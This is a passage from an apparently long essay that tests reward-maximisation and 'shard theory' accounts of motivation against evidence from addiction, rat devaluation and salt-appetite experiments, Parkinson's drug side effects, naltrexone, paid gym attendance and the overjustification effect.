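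The philosopher Hanna Pickard's book *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2025) takes its title from the older animal experiments, in which the animals had nothing to do but take the drug. She argues that people keep using drugs despite great harm to themselves for reasons that vary from person to person, and that relief from suffering is only one of them. For some, being an addict has become part of who they are, and giving up drugs would mean losing that identity and their friends. Others hate themselves and don't mind the damage, or even want it.

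The last group is hard to describe as maximising reward. A man who uses heroin because he thinks he deserves to be ruined isn't using it for lack of a better alternative, and the harm that should put him off is part of the attraction. Calling his ruin rewarding would make "reward" mean whatever he pursues. Shard theorists can more easily explain the variety of motives, but they still have to explain how reinforcement could teach someone to seek his own harm.

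### What drug choices can decide

Drug choices are good evidence against the simplest version of each model. If animals simply maximised dopamine, they should not have preferred saccharin to cocaine, and if cues entirely controlled people's choices, people should not have taken $5 instead of a dose.

They are much less useful for choosing between the planning version and a shard theory that allows for foresight, because experience changes learned estimates and shards together. Suppose a dose of cocaine gives a user 4 units of reward and a voucher gives him 5. If he has tried both many times, his estimates will be close to 4 and 5, so the planning version predicts that he will take the voucher. The same history will have reinforced taking the voucher more than taking the dose, so the shard theory predicts the same choice. If the experimenter then halves the voucher, both theories predict that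 he will eventually switch to cocaine. They might disagree about how quickly, but shard theorists haven't said how fast a shard should weaken.

A version of the earlier test with a newly needed food could separate the two models. Suppose a smoker has only ever smoked when cheerful. A doctor tells him, truthfully, that nicotine would also calm him when he is miserable, and the next day he gets terrible news. If he chooses by estimating what each plan would bring, the news should make him want a cigarette more than usual. If he has to feel the relief before misery can make him want one, the news should make little difference to how much he wants one. Hogarth's experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because people who already smoke or drink to cope have felt the relief many times.

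## Food that has lost its worth and salt that has gained it

Psychologists have run tests much like the one with the smoker, mostly on rats. In some experiments they spoil a food that the animal has learned to work for. In others they give it a sudden need for something it has always found disgusting. They then watch what it does before it can learn from experience that anything has changed.

### Rats that stop pressing and rats that don't

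A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may want the pellets, or it may only have a tendency to press whenever it sees the lever. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used a procedure called outcome devaluation to tell these possibilities apart.

First, the rats learned to press a lever for pellets. Then, with no lever available, they ate the same pellets and were injected with lithium chloride, which made them sick. After enough of these pairings, they no longer wanted the pellets. Finally, they got the lever back, but pressing it now delivered nothing. If it had still delivered pellets, even a rat with no idea what it was pressing for could have tasted one, disliked it and gradually stopped pressing. Without pellets, a rat had a reason to press less only if it connected pressing with the pellets and remembered that the pellets were now bad.

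The rats did press less, so they had been pressing at least partly to get the pellets. But Adams found in 1982 that the effect depended on how much the rats had practised. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets lost their worth, while rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose pellets were still good. On the usual interpretation, described by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, repetition moves control from a goal-directed system to a habit system, in which the surroundings trigger the action directly.

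The rats that kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted are evidence against signal-seeking as a complete account of behaviour. Either a simple shard or an outdated estimate of the pellets' value could explain why they kept pressing.

The order of events is awkward for shard theorists, though. In their story about the baby, a crude tendency to grab comes first, and an attachment to juice as a thing in the world comes later. Adams's rats, by contrast, began by pressing for pellets, and with practice their pressing came to depend less on what the pellets were worth. A shard theorist can reply that the baby's world model is still growing, whereas a rat in a small box soon has nothing more to learn. But the tendencies that have been reinforced longest may be the ones that have least to do with anything the animal wants.

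The persistent rats may also have had a goal, but a vague one. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that long training can make an animal's expectation of a reward less specific. They compare this to smelling food from a nearby building at lunchtime and feeling hungry without knowing what is cooking. A rat that expects "something tasty" has no reason to stop pressing when one kind of pellet has made it ill. If so, overtrained rats still want food, but the devaluation test does not detect this because it devalues only one food.

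### Trying to build habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the same effect of practice in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, each signalled by its own pattern on a screen. About half trained for one day and the rest for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. In the test, the one-day group cut back on pressing for that snack, while the three-day group largely carried on.

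De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra practice, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students avoided mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal on the same side. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students who had practised more were no worse at ignoring the warning for that wrist. Longer practice also made no difference with a loud noise instead of the shock, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

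The shock experiment alone would prove little, because thirty-three trials is not much practice. The failures to repeat Tricomi's result matter more, and larger studies have also failed to repeat it. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes a multi-laboratory study by Eva Pool and colleagues (2022), with an analysis registered in advance, and another attempt that, like Tricomi's, used a brain scanner. In both, people cut back on the unwanted snack about equally after short and long training.

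The same paper argues that weak devaluation can make ordinary choices look like habits. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps may still want another and press the key to get it. It suggests that people who found the food truly unpleasant could refrain from pressing the key, however long they had trained.

Perhaps the training was also too short and too artificial. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar places and with gaps between repetitions, while laboratory training usually crams practice into a few sessions. A few newer experiments have found an effect of training. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people who had practised longer made more slips in a maze task. The researchers expected the effect to weaken when they removed the task's multi-step structure, but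 it remained about as reliable (p = 0.020, compared with 0.011). When they also removed the need to switch between contexts, they found only a trend.

So far, there is only weak evidence that practice alone turns a person's deliberate action into a habit. This is a problem for anyone using Adams's rats as a model of human motivation, whether they favour reward maximisation or learned value shards.

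### Stale popcorn

David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) avoided the training problem by using a habit people already had. They gave cinema-goers free popcorn, either fresh or a week old. People who didn't usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale. Those with a strong popcorn habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they said they disliked it. When participants watched music videos in a campus meeting room instead, those with a strong cinema-popcorn habit ate less stale popcorn than fresh.

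This is close to what shard theorists would predict. The pull towards popcorn was strong where people had often eaten it and much weaker elsewhere, and it didn't depend on how much they were enjoying it. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, a review of such research, likewise concludes that familiar contexts bring a habitual response to mind directly and that no hidden goal is needed to explain this.

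But in a further experiment, the researchers asked some cinema-goers to eat with the hand they didn't normally use, and even people with a strong habit ate less of the stale popcorn. They were still in a cinema with popcorn in front of them, so a shard that aimed at popcorn should have been as active as ever, and eating with the other hand is easy. Years of cinema visits seem to have mainly strengthened a sequence of movements. When the researchers disrupted that sequence, people noticed what they were eating and acted on their current tastes.

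A defender of reward maximisation can also explain this result. Stale popcorn is only slightly unpleasant, and paying attention to each handful takes effort and distracts from the film. The study also compared people who already differed in their habits and may have differed in other ways. Comparing the cinema with the meeting room helps rule out those other differences, but only if they didn't also affect how people reacted to the change of room.

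### A habit with no value in it

If the cinema-goers were simply repeating what they had done before, reward may play a smaller part in habits than either model assumes. Many modellers treat habits as products of model-free learning, which stores a value for each action. In *Habits without Values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig return to the older idea that people and animals form habits just by repeating what they do.

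In their model, every action has a habit strength, H, in each situation. Whenever the animal acts, the strengths for that situation change by

H(new) = H(old) + α × (a − H(old))

where a is 1 for the action it took and 0 for every other action, and α is a learning rate. If α is 0.1 and a rat presses the lever every time, the strength of pressing goes from 0 to 0.1 after one press, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. The strength of anything else it might have done there falls towards 0.

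Reward doesn't appear in this rule. It matters only at the start, because a separate goal-directed system has to give the rat some reason to press repeatedly. Both systems then contribute to each choice, and habits gain influence as they get stronger. Suppose that the pellets have been spoiled, so that the goal-directed system now scores pressing at −0.5. After ten presses, with a weight of 0.2 on habit and 0.8 on goals, pressing scores 0.2 × 0.65 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.27, and the rat stops. After fifty presses, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.39, and the rat goes on pressing. (The weights here are only for illustration.)

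A stored model-free value would also persist after the pellets were spoiled, so devaluation can't separate the two kinds of habit. On the model-free account, bigger rewards should make stronger habits, whereas only the number of repetitions should matter on Miller and colleagues' account.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal in mouse brains that behaves much like the term a − H(old). The mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to go left for one and right for the other to get a reward. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine responded to reward in the familiar way. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine on one side of the brain rose when the mouse moved towards the other side, and it hardly responded to reward, even when the reward was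 larger or smaller than expected.

This movement signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the movement was the same. We would expect this if the signal measured how surprising an action was in the situation, a quantity the researchers call an action prediction error.

They also triggered dopamine release in the tail artificially while mice were choosing a particular side in response to a sound. The mice became more likely to choose that side over a session, but not on the stimulated trials themselves, so the dopamine was reinforcing the choice rather than directly causing it. The mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they had received the stimulation. It had strengthened a behaviour without becoming something they wanted, unlike the current that Olds's rats kept returning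 for.

In a computer simulation, a learner with only this repetition system never mastered the task, because it kept choosing left and right at random. A learner that also had reward learning improved faster than one with reward learning alone. Results in mice were consistent with these roles for the two systems. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and disturbed the mice's choices consistently only once they were getting more than about 65 per cent right.

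Greenstreet and colleagues use models like Miller's to connect their signal to persistence after devaluation. They didn't devalue a reward to test whether the mice would persist. It is also unclear whether the region has only one function, since dopamine there also responds to threats, in some of the same mice.

If people have a similar system, it would help shard theorists explain how some tendencies outlast the rewards that built them. Repetition could keep a tendency strong for years after the reward had gone. The problem for shard theorists is that something other than reinforcement by the reward signal would then be helping to maintain the shard. A system that only repeats movements is also a poor candidate for a value, because it wouldn't distinguish between preserving a tic and preserving a friendship.

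### A disgusting taste becomes attractive overnight

When a disgusting thing becomes valuable instead, the animal may have no good experience of it to draw on.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with two levers, each sliding out of a wall with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted salt water, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. After the other appeared, the rat got a squirt of sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats couldn't change any of this by pressing the levers or keeping away from them.

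The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. None of the rats had ever been short of salt.

The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs hadn't made them keener on levers in general. Most of them also licked their lips or paws towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, as rats do when they taste something pleasant.

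They tasted the salt water again only afterwards, and they now reacted to it as pleasant. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, they lost most of their interest in the lever, although they hadn't tasted the salt water in between.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the rats may have learned from the sugar lever that a lever can be attractive. That might explain why they showed their new interest by nibbling the metal lever, but it can't explain why they chose the salt lever over the one that predicted nothing.

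### Why past reinforcement can't produce this

In the prediction-error model, the rat's estimate for the salt lever depends only on what has followed the lever. If each disgusting squirt counts as −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate is about −0.995 after 50 squirts. The injections give the rat no new experience of the lever, so the estimate should be the same the next morning. Even if every later squirt counted as +1, the rat would need seven of them before its estimate rose above 0, whereas the real rats needed none.

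A policy-gradient rule also fails to explain why the rats approached the salt lever. They had never received anything good after approaching it, so reinforcement could not have produced a tendency to do so. Miller's repetition rule would have strengthened turning away, since that is what the rats had been doing.

In 2009, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed a formula for such reversals in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. When an animal meets a cue, the model adjusts the cue's learned value by a factor, κ, that reflects the current state of the animal's body and brain. In one version, ignoring anything expected later, the cue's pull is its learned value plus the logarithm of κ. In the rat's normal state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull stays at the learned value of about −1. If salt hunger raises κ to 20, the logarithm is about 3 and the pull becomes about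 +2.

This describes the change without explaining it, as Dayan and Berridge point out. The brain must somehow apply the large κ to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever. A stored value of −1 isn't enough to identify the salt lever, because −1 could equally stand for a bitter taste or a shock. So the rat must have learned which taste the lever predicted, not just that something bad was coming.

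Dayan and Berridge therefore treat the result as a simple form of model-based evaluation. The rat predicts saltiness and then works out what saltiness is worth to it now. In symbols, the pull of the lever is

V(lever, state) = P(salt after lever) × r(salt, state)

where P is a probability and r depends on the body. With P at 1, V changes from −1 to +1 as soon as r does.

Two studies provide independent evidence that animals learn links of this sort. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, showed that feeding rats until they were full reduced the dopamine released in response to a food cue immediately, without further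 pairings of the cue and the food.

### Where the new worth comes from

The rat had never been short of salt before, so it had no memory of salt tasting good. Dayan and Berridge say there is no complete account of how its brain could still predict that salt would be good, but they cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to a learned salt cue when they became short of salt. This suggests that older parts of the brain do the revaluing, and that evolution built in much of the process.

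In Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic theory, a squirt of salt that is bad for a rat with enough salt is good for a depleted one, which supplies the missing value. But this explains the approach to the lever only if the lever makes the rat expect salt. A rat that had stored only the old negative reward would still stay away.

A learner can do this without elaborate planning. *Reward Bases* (2024) describes a model that keeps a separate running prediction for each kind of reward and weights them by current need. If the lever predicts 1 unit of salt and no sugar, changing the weight on salt from −1 to +2 immediately changes the lever's value from −1 to +2. Ordinary prediction-error learning can maintain each prediction. So whether the rats were being "model-based" is partly a matter of definition, but they did need a memory of what had followed the lever, stored separately from how good it had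 been.

Dopamine's role is uncertain. Robinson and Berridge examined other rats and found that a salt cue and salt hunger together raised activity in the brain's dopamine regions much more than salt hunger alone did. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of those regions, had no effect on rats' salt appetite. Dopamine may affect how strongly the cue attracts rats but not the appetite itself.

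### What shard theorists could reply

A simple version of shard theory wrongly predicts that the lever would keep repelling the rats until they had tasted the salt water again and liked it. The simplest planning account also fails, because its stored estimate of reward would have stayed negative. The correct prediction comes from an account in which the animal predicts an outcome and evaluates it by its present needs.

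This gives little support to the idea that rats seek their own reward signal. A rat that did so would have had to predict that salt would now trigger the signal, and nothing in its experience suggested that.

A shard theorist's best reply is probably that salt hunger is innate, while Pope and Turner offer shards as an account of learned values, not reflexes. Approaching and nibbling are standard rat responses to a cue for food, and these rats gained nothing by them. On this reply, the experiment shows an old survival circuit at work and is not evidence against shard theory's account of friendship and ambition.

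This saves the theory, but only if an innate circuit can respond to a learned prediction. With no salt to taste, the circuit responded to a learned prediction of salt, set off by a piece of metal that it could not have evolved to recognise. Byrnes proposed the same arrangement for the thought of an unseen spider. Once shard theorists accept it for salt, they need to say which other predictions innate circuits can evaluate directly. If these include predictions of companionship, status or safety, much of what people want could change with their needs, without any reinforcement first. If they include only predictions about a few bodily shortages, shards can still explain most of what people want.

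Shard theorists have some better evidence from experiments where rats had to act to get salt. According to Robinson and Berridge, when rats in several earlier studies first became short of salt, they did not work for it until they had tasted it in that state. Dayan and Berridge describe a similar result from the 1950s. Rats that had always run a maze when thirsty kept going to the water when they were suddenly hungry, and ignored the place where there was food. Once they had eaten there while hungry, they switched.

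As the simple shard picture predicts, a new need didn't change what these rats worked for until they had felt the benefit. But there are exceptions, including a study in which salt-hungry rats pressed more on a lever that had earlier come with salt. Dayan and Berridge mention another explanation for the failures to adjust. The rats may have worked out that salt or food would now be valuable, but relied on habit because they were unsure of this in such an unfamiliar state, until a taste removed the doubt.

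We can't yet say which pattern people would follow. Few people today have ever been badly short of salt, so they would make good subjects, but no experiment described here has made people that short of salt and then shown them a cue for a taste they had always found revolting. Most human choices resemble the maze more than the squirt of salt water, because people usually have to act to get what they need. If people also had to feel the benefit of something before they would work for it, a new need would change what caught their attention well before it changed what they worked for.

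## Reward added, blocked or withdrawn: Parkinson's drugs, naltrexone and paid exercise

In the salt experiments, the rats' needs changed while the reward stayed the same, but doctors and economists sometimes change the reward instead. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate the brain's dopamine system all day, and naltrexone reduces the pleasure of drinking. Universities and employers have paid people to go to the gym for a month and then stopped paying. If past reward builds values, people should keep some of their new interests for a while after the reward ends, whereas if they follow the reward they expect, they should change their behaviour as soon as they learn that the reward has changed.

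### Gambling on dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, and patients gradually lose control of their movements. Doctors can prescribe levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take agonists begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which neurologists call impulse control disorders.

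In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found an impulse control disorder in 17.1 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found similar rates in Luxembourg, 15.4 and 6.9 per cent. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45 per cent of patients reported at least one compulsive behaviour, but it also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medicine.

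Doctors don't prescribe agonists at random, so these comparisons could mislead. However, the risk also rises with the dose, according to the Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*. In that study, 12.7 per cent of patients with Parkinson's had an impulse control disorder, compared with 1.6 per cent of people without Parkinson's.

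Shard theorists would expect a drug that secretly boosted the reward signal during card games to make people fonder of cards. Dopamine agonists are the nearest thing to such a drug, though they act all day, not just when the patient wins. One explanation of how they cause gambling is that constant stimulation hides the dip in dopamine that normally follows a loss. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that Parkinson's patients learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones when on medication, and the reverse when off it.

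Suppose a slot machine takes 1 unit per spin and pays back 8 one time in ten. The player gains 7 on a win and loses 1 otherwise, so he loses 0.2 per spin on average. If he learns equally from wins and losses, his estimate of a spin's value will settle around −0.2. If the drug halves his learning rate for losses, from 0.1 to 0.05, his estimate will settle around +0.45, and he will want to keep playing even though he still loses money on average.

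If he stops taking the drug and keeps playing, his losses will correct the estimate, which on average falls below zero after about 12 spins. But if he stays at home, he learns nothing new about the machine, and his estimate should remain at +0.45. A shard, too, should weaken only when he acts on it and loses. So if patients lose the urge to gamble after stopping the drug, without gambling again, the drug probably wasn't working through learned values of either kind. It may instead have strengthened the pull of gambling while it was in the body, much as salt hunger changed the pull of the lever in Zhang and Berridge's formula.

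Most patients recover, but it is unclear how quickly. Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008) followed up 15 patients with these disorders by telephone. All 12 who had stopped or greatly reduced their agonist reported some improvement, and 10 of them no longer met the criteria for a disorder. These patients were taking more levodopa, so their total dose of dopamine medication had hardly changed, which suggests that the agonists themselves were responsible for the disorders. But the follow-up came more than two years later on average, which is long enough for a great deal of learning.

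Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed about 400 French patients for up to five years. They estimated that 46 per cent developed a disorder, including about half of those who had ever taken an agonist and 12 per cent of those who hadn't. When patients stopped the agonist, their symptoms went away gradually. That fits a learned value better than a pull that lasts only as long as the drug. The evidence isn't decisive, because doctors often reduce these drugs slowly and the brain may need time to readjust.

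Some other evidence suggests that the effect builds up. *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations*, a study of 100 patients, found that those who had taken the agonist ropinirole for longer had worse impulse control. Binck and colleagues found that the disorders became more common among agonist users over two years. However, people treated for longer have usually also been ill for longer. The Spanish patients who developed a disorder were also more likely to have had one before, so in some cases the drug may have revived an old attachment.

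Better records of recovery would help. In *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018) found only four earlier reports on how often these behaviours go away. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among current users. That difference probably understates the benefit of stopping, since doctors take patients off agonists partly because of such behaviour.

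In the planning version, a man who learns that his pills make slot machines attractive has a reason to immediately lower his estimate of gambling's reward. De Font-Reaulx's agent would do the same, because it would treat the excitement as misleading evidence. On the shard picture, the news would help only by activating his other values, such as his concern for his savings. It would be useful to know how many patients stop gambling after hearing the explanation but before changing their dose. Doctors have little reason to delay the change to find out, although changing the dose can also do harm. In Lu, Xun and Wang's *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, stopping the agonist brought back the patient's tremor and unsteady walking.

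### Drinking on naltrexone

When someone drinks alcohol, the brain releases its own opioids, which contribute to the pleasure and help raise dopamine. Naltrexone blocks the receptors these opioids act on. *Comorbidity of Alcoholism and Psychiatric Disorders* describes three early trials, with 70, 97 and 131 patients. In each, patients on naltrexone were less likely than those on a placebo to relapse into heavy drinking. Later results were more mixed, and *Treatment Implications*, a 2008 review, cites two meta-analyses that suggest only a modest effect on relapse.

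The psychologist David Sinclair argued in 2001 that doctors were often using naltrexone wrongly by giving it to patients who had already stopped drinking, in the hope of keeping them sober. He thought it worked by extinction, the weakening of a learned response when the usual reward no longer follows it. He therefore argued that patients should take naltrexone and then drink, because a patient who never drinks on the drug cannot learn that drinking is no longer rewarding.

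Suppose a man expects 5 units of reward from a drink and naltrexone reduces the actual reward to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, his estimate falls to about 1.5 after 20 drinks. If he instead spends the same weeks on naltrexone without drinking, his estimate stays at 5, and he will be as tempted as ever when he stops taking it. If the man who drank on naltrexone stops taking it and drinks again, each drink brings 5 units, and his estimate rises back to about 3.8 after ten drinks.

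The simple REINFORCE rule doesn't predict extinction here, because a drink that brings a reward of 1 still strengthens the tendency to drink. Shard theorists could use the version that subtracts the expected reward. But shards would then follow changes in reward much as learned estimates do, and the theorists would find it harder to explain why any value outlasts its reward.

A signal-seeker who understands the pills should drink less from the first evening, without needing extinction, because he knows that alcohol will be less enjoyable. He could also skip the pill on any night when he wants to enjoy a drink. Naltrexone does work best for people who take it as prescribed, according to *Pharmacoprophylaxis of alcohol dependence*, a review of 14 trials. Someone who takes a pill to enjoy alcohol less must want something other than that night's pleasure, though it could be the greater pleasure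 of a sober life.

In the trial of 70 patients, Joseph Volpicelli and colleagues found that most of naltrexone's benefit came after patients had a drink. Of the 20 patients on placebo who tried alcohol, 19 relapsed, compared with 8 of the 16 on naltrexone. This fits Sinclair's account, but the same result would occur if the drug made the second and third drinks of an evening less appealing, without any learning.

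Sinclair's best evidence is a Finnish trial by Pekka Heinälä and colleagues, who gave naltrexone or a placebo to 121 people who were still drinking. They took it daily for 12 weeks, then for another 20 weeks only when they craved alcohol or thought they were likely to drink. Naltrexone did better than the placebo when patients also learned skills for coping with drinking, but not when their therapists encouraged complete abstinence. Sinclair would expect this, since patients who are trying not to drink have fewer chances to unlearn the reward. But the therapy itself also differed, so how much patients drank on the drug may not explain the result.

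The broader evidence is less favourable to Sinclair. *Medications for the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, a 2023 review, cites a meta-analysis in which naltrexone worked better if patients had gone through detoxification and stayed abstinent for long enough before starting it. If the drug worked only by extinction, abstinence beforehand shouldn't help. The meta-analysis doesn't rule extinction out, because patients who manage to abstain first may be more determined or more reliable about taking their pills, but extinction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

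Six of the 14 trials in the earlier review followed patients for 14–40 weeks after treatment, and the benefits began to fade once patients stopped taking naltrexone. This could be because they were relearning that alcohol is rewarding, as in the example, or because the drug had suppressed the pleasure only while they were taking it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare patients who had often drunk on naltrexone with patients who had taken it without drinking, and record how strongly each group was drawn to its first drink without the drug after treatment.

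### Paying people to go to the gym

Patients may not notice when Parkinson's drugs or naltrexone change the reward inside the brain, but someone who is paid to exercise knows exactly when the money stops. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) offered students at the University of Chicago $25 to visit the campus gym once, then offered half of them another $100 to go eight more times in the next four weeks. The students offered the extra $100 went 0.60 times a week before the experiment and 1.24 times a week in the seven weeks after the payments ended. Attendance hardly changed among the students who had to go only once, or among a control group who didn't have to go.

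A second experiment, in San Diego, followed students for 13 weeks after a month in which some of them had to go to the gym eight times. Those students went from 0.52 to 1.46 visits a week, while the control group rose only from 0.81 to 1.10. Charness and Gneezy paid everyone in this experiment $175, so the extra visits can't be due to some students being paid more than others.

In both experiments, the whole gain came from people who had previously gone less than once a week. In San Diego, their average rose from 0.2 visits to 1.4, and 26 of the 49 became regular visitors. Attendance showed no clear decline before the records stopped at the end of the academic year.

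Later work found weaker evidence of a lasting effect. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) repeated the experiment at Berkeley with people who said they didn't exercise regularly. They reported a small increase in gym attendance in the eight weeks after the payments, which had mostly disappeared by the time students returned from a four-week winter break. However, März (2019) showed in *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* that some of their statistics were wrong and that the correct figures don't confirm any lasting effect.

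*Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012) studied 1,000 employees of a large American company instead of students. Some of them earned $10 per gym visit, for up to three visits a week, for four weeks. Their attendance doubled during that month and then mostly fell back. Over the rest of the year, the payments had no significant effect on the paid group as a whole, though a few per cent of people who hadn't belonged to the gym before kept going.

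| Study | Payment | Extra visits a week while paid | Extra visits a week over the next 7–9 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Gneezy | $100 for eight visits in four weeks (Chicago) | about 1.5, as Acland and Levy calculated from the same data | about 0.6 |
| Acland and Levy | $100 for two visits a week over four weeks | 1.45 | 0.19, disputed by März |
| Royer and colleagues | $10 a visit, up to three a week for four weeks | 0.56 | 0.11 |

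The largest test is *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), which compared 54 four-week programmes at an American gym chain. About 45 per cent increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent, but only 8 per cent had a measurable effect after they ended. That is about four programmes, when chance alone would produce one or two. The others may have had lasting effects that were too small to detect. If a programme raises visits by 15 per cent and a third of the increase persists, the remaining 5 per cent is hard to detect even in a large study. Among the programmes that worked at first, the share of the effect that persisted was similar to that in earlier research.

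Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered new members of a private gym $30 or $60 for going nine times in their first six weeks (*Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*). The payments moderately increased attendance during that period and had no effect on later visits.

People's gym attendance mostly followed the payments. Acland and Levy's participants also received a coupon that paid between $1 and $7 for each visit in one week. The $1 coupons added about 0.6 visits that week and the $7 coupons about 2.4. Any theory of motivation must explain such quick responses to a known reward, and shard theory can do so through a general attachment to money. It has more trouble explaining why a month of rewarded visits usually had so little lasting effect on attendance.

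Shard theorists can point out that the money came late. The students got their $100 after the month was over, and Royer and colleagues posted their payments more than eight weeks after the last rewarded visit. If credit assignment covers only the previous half minute, a posted cheque would strengthen the habit of opening the post, if anything, and not the tendency to walk to the gym. People may also have thought about the money on their way there, in which case any shard they built would be for earning it. This is a reasonable defence, but it implies that paying someone on the spot, while they are enjoying the exercise, should have a longer-lasting effect. The gym studies didn't compare immediate payment with delayed payment.

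Repetition alone doesn't predict much either. In Miller and colleagues' model of habits without values, a person who goes to the gym two evenings a week practises staying at home on the other five. If all evenings count as the same situation, the habit of going settles at a strength of about 0.3 and the habit of staying at home at about 0.7.

The minority who kept going are easier to explain. They may have found that they liked the gym, which would correct a learned estimate. They may have got fit enough for exercise to hurt less, which is close to Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption. Or they may have made friends there. Acland and Levy doubt that discoveries or friendships would disappear over a four-week holiday. A stock that fades by a tenth each day would be almost gone by then, but if März is right that there was no lasting effect at Berkeley, there is no loss to explain.

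Royer and colleagues got a longer-lasting result by adding a commitment. After the paid month, they let some employees stake their own money on not going more than 14 days without a visit over the next two months, with the stake going to charity if they failed. Only 12 per cent accepted, staking $58 on average, but attendance in the group that got the offer was about 25 per cent above the control group's over the rest of the year. The employees who signed up expected to need a push later. They resemble the drinker who plans a route that avoids the bar, and a maximiser who discounts the future too steeply could also make such a plan. The extra two months may also have given people more time to become attached to exercise.

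### When a reward reduces interest

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found that a reward can reduce people's interest in an activity they already enjoy. They chose nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One or two weeks later they put the pens out again during free play, without offering certificates. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much time drawing as the children in either of the other groups.

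Simple reward learning doesn't predict this. Suppose drawing brings a child 3 units of reward and the certificate adds 2, so her estimate of the reward from drawing rises towards 5. When the certificates stop, drawing brings less than she expected, and her estimate should fall back towards 3, where it started, but not below it. The simplest shard theory does worse, because the certificate was an additional reward for drawing and should have made her keener on it.

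The children who got a surprise certificate received the same reward and lost no interest, so the effect depended on what the children believed while they were drawing. Shard theorists would partly expect this. A child who draws while thinking about a certificate should strengthen a tendency to draw for certificates, which would no longer motivate her once there were none to earn. But this explains only why the certificate didn't increase her interest in drawing. It doesn't explain why her interest fell, since her earlier liking for the pens should remain.

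Lepper and his colleagues suggested that children infer their motives partly from the circumstances, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize is why she draws. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later proposed that an offer of payment can suggest a task isn't fun, since adults don't usually have to pay children to do fun things. The planning version can use either explanation, because an inference can change an estimate without any new reward. De Font-Reaulx's agent might also attribute some of its enjoyment to the prize and so value the drawing less. All three explanations, though, depend on the child's reasoning about the reward rather than on the reward itself.

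In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments on the effect. People who expected a tangible reward just for taking part later spent 0.40 standard deviations less free time on the activity than unrewarded people. At that difference, about 66 per cent of unrewarded people spent more time on it than the average rewarded person. Praise increased interest.

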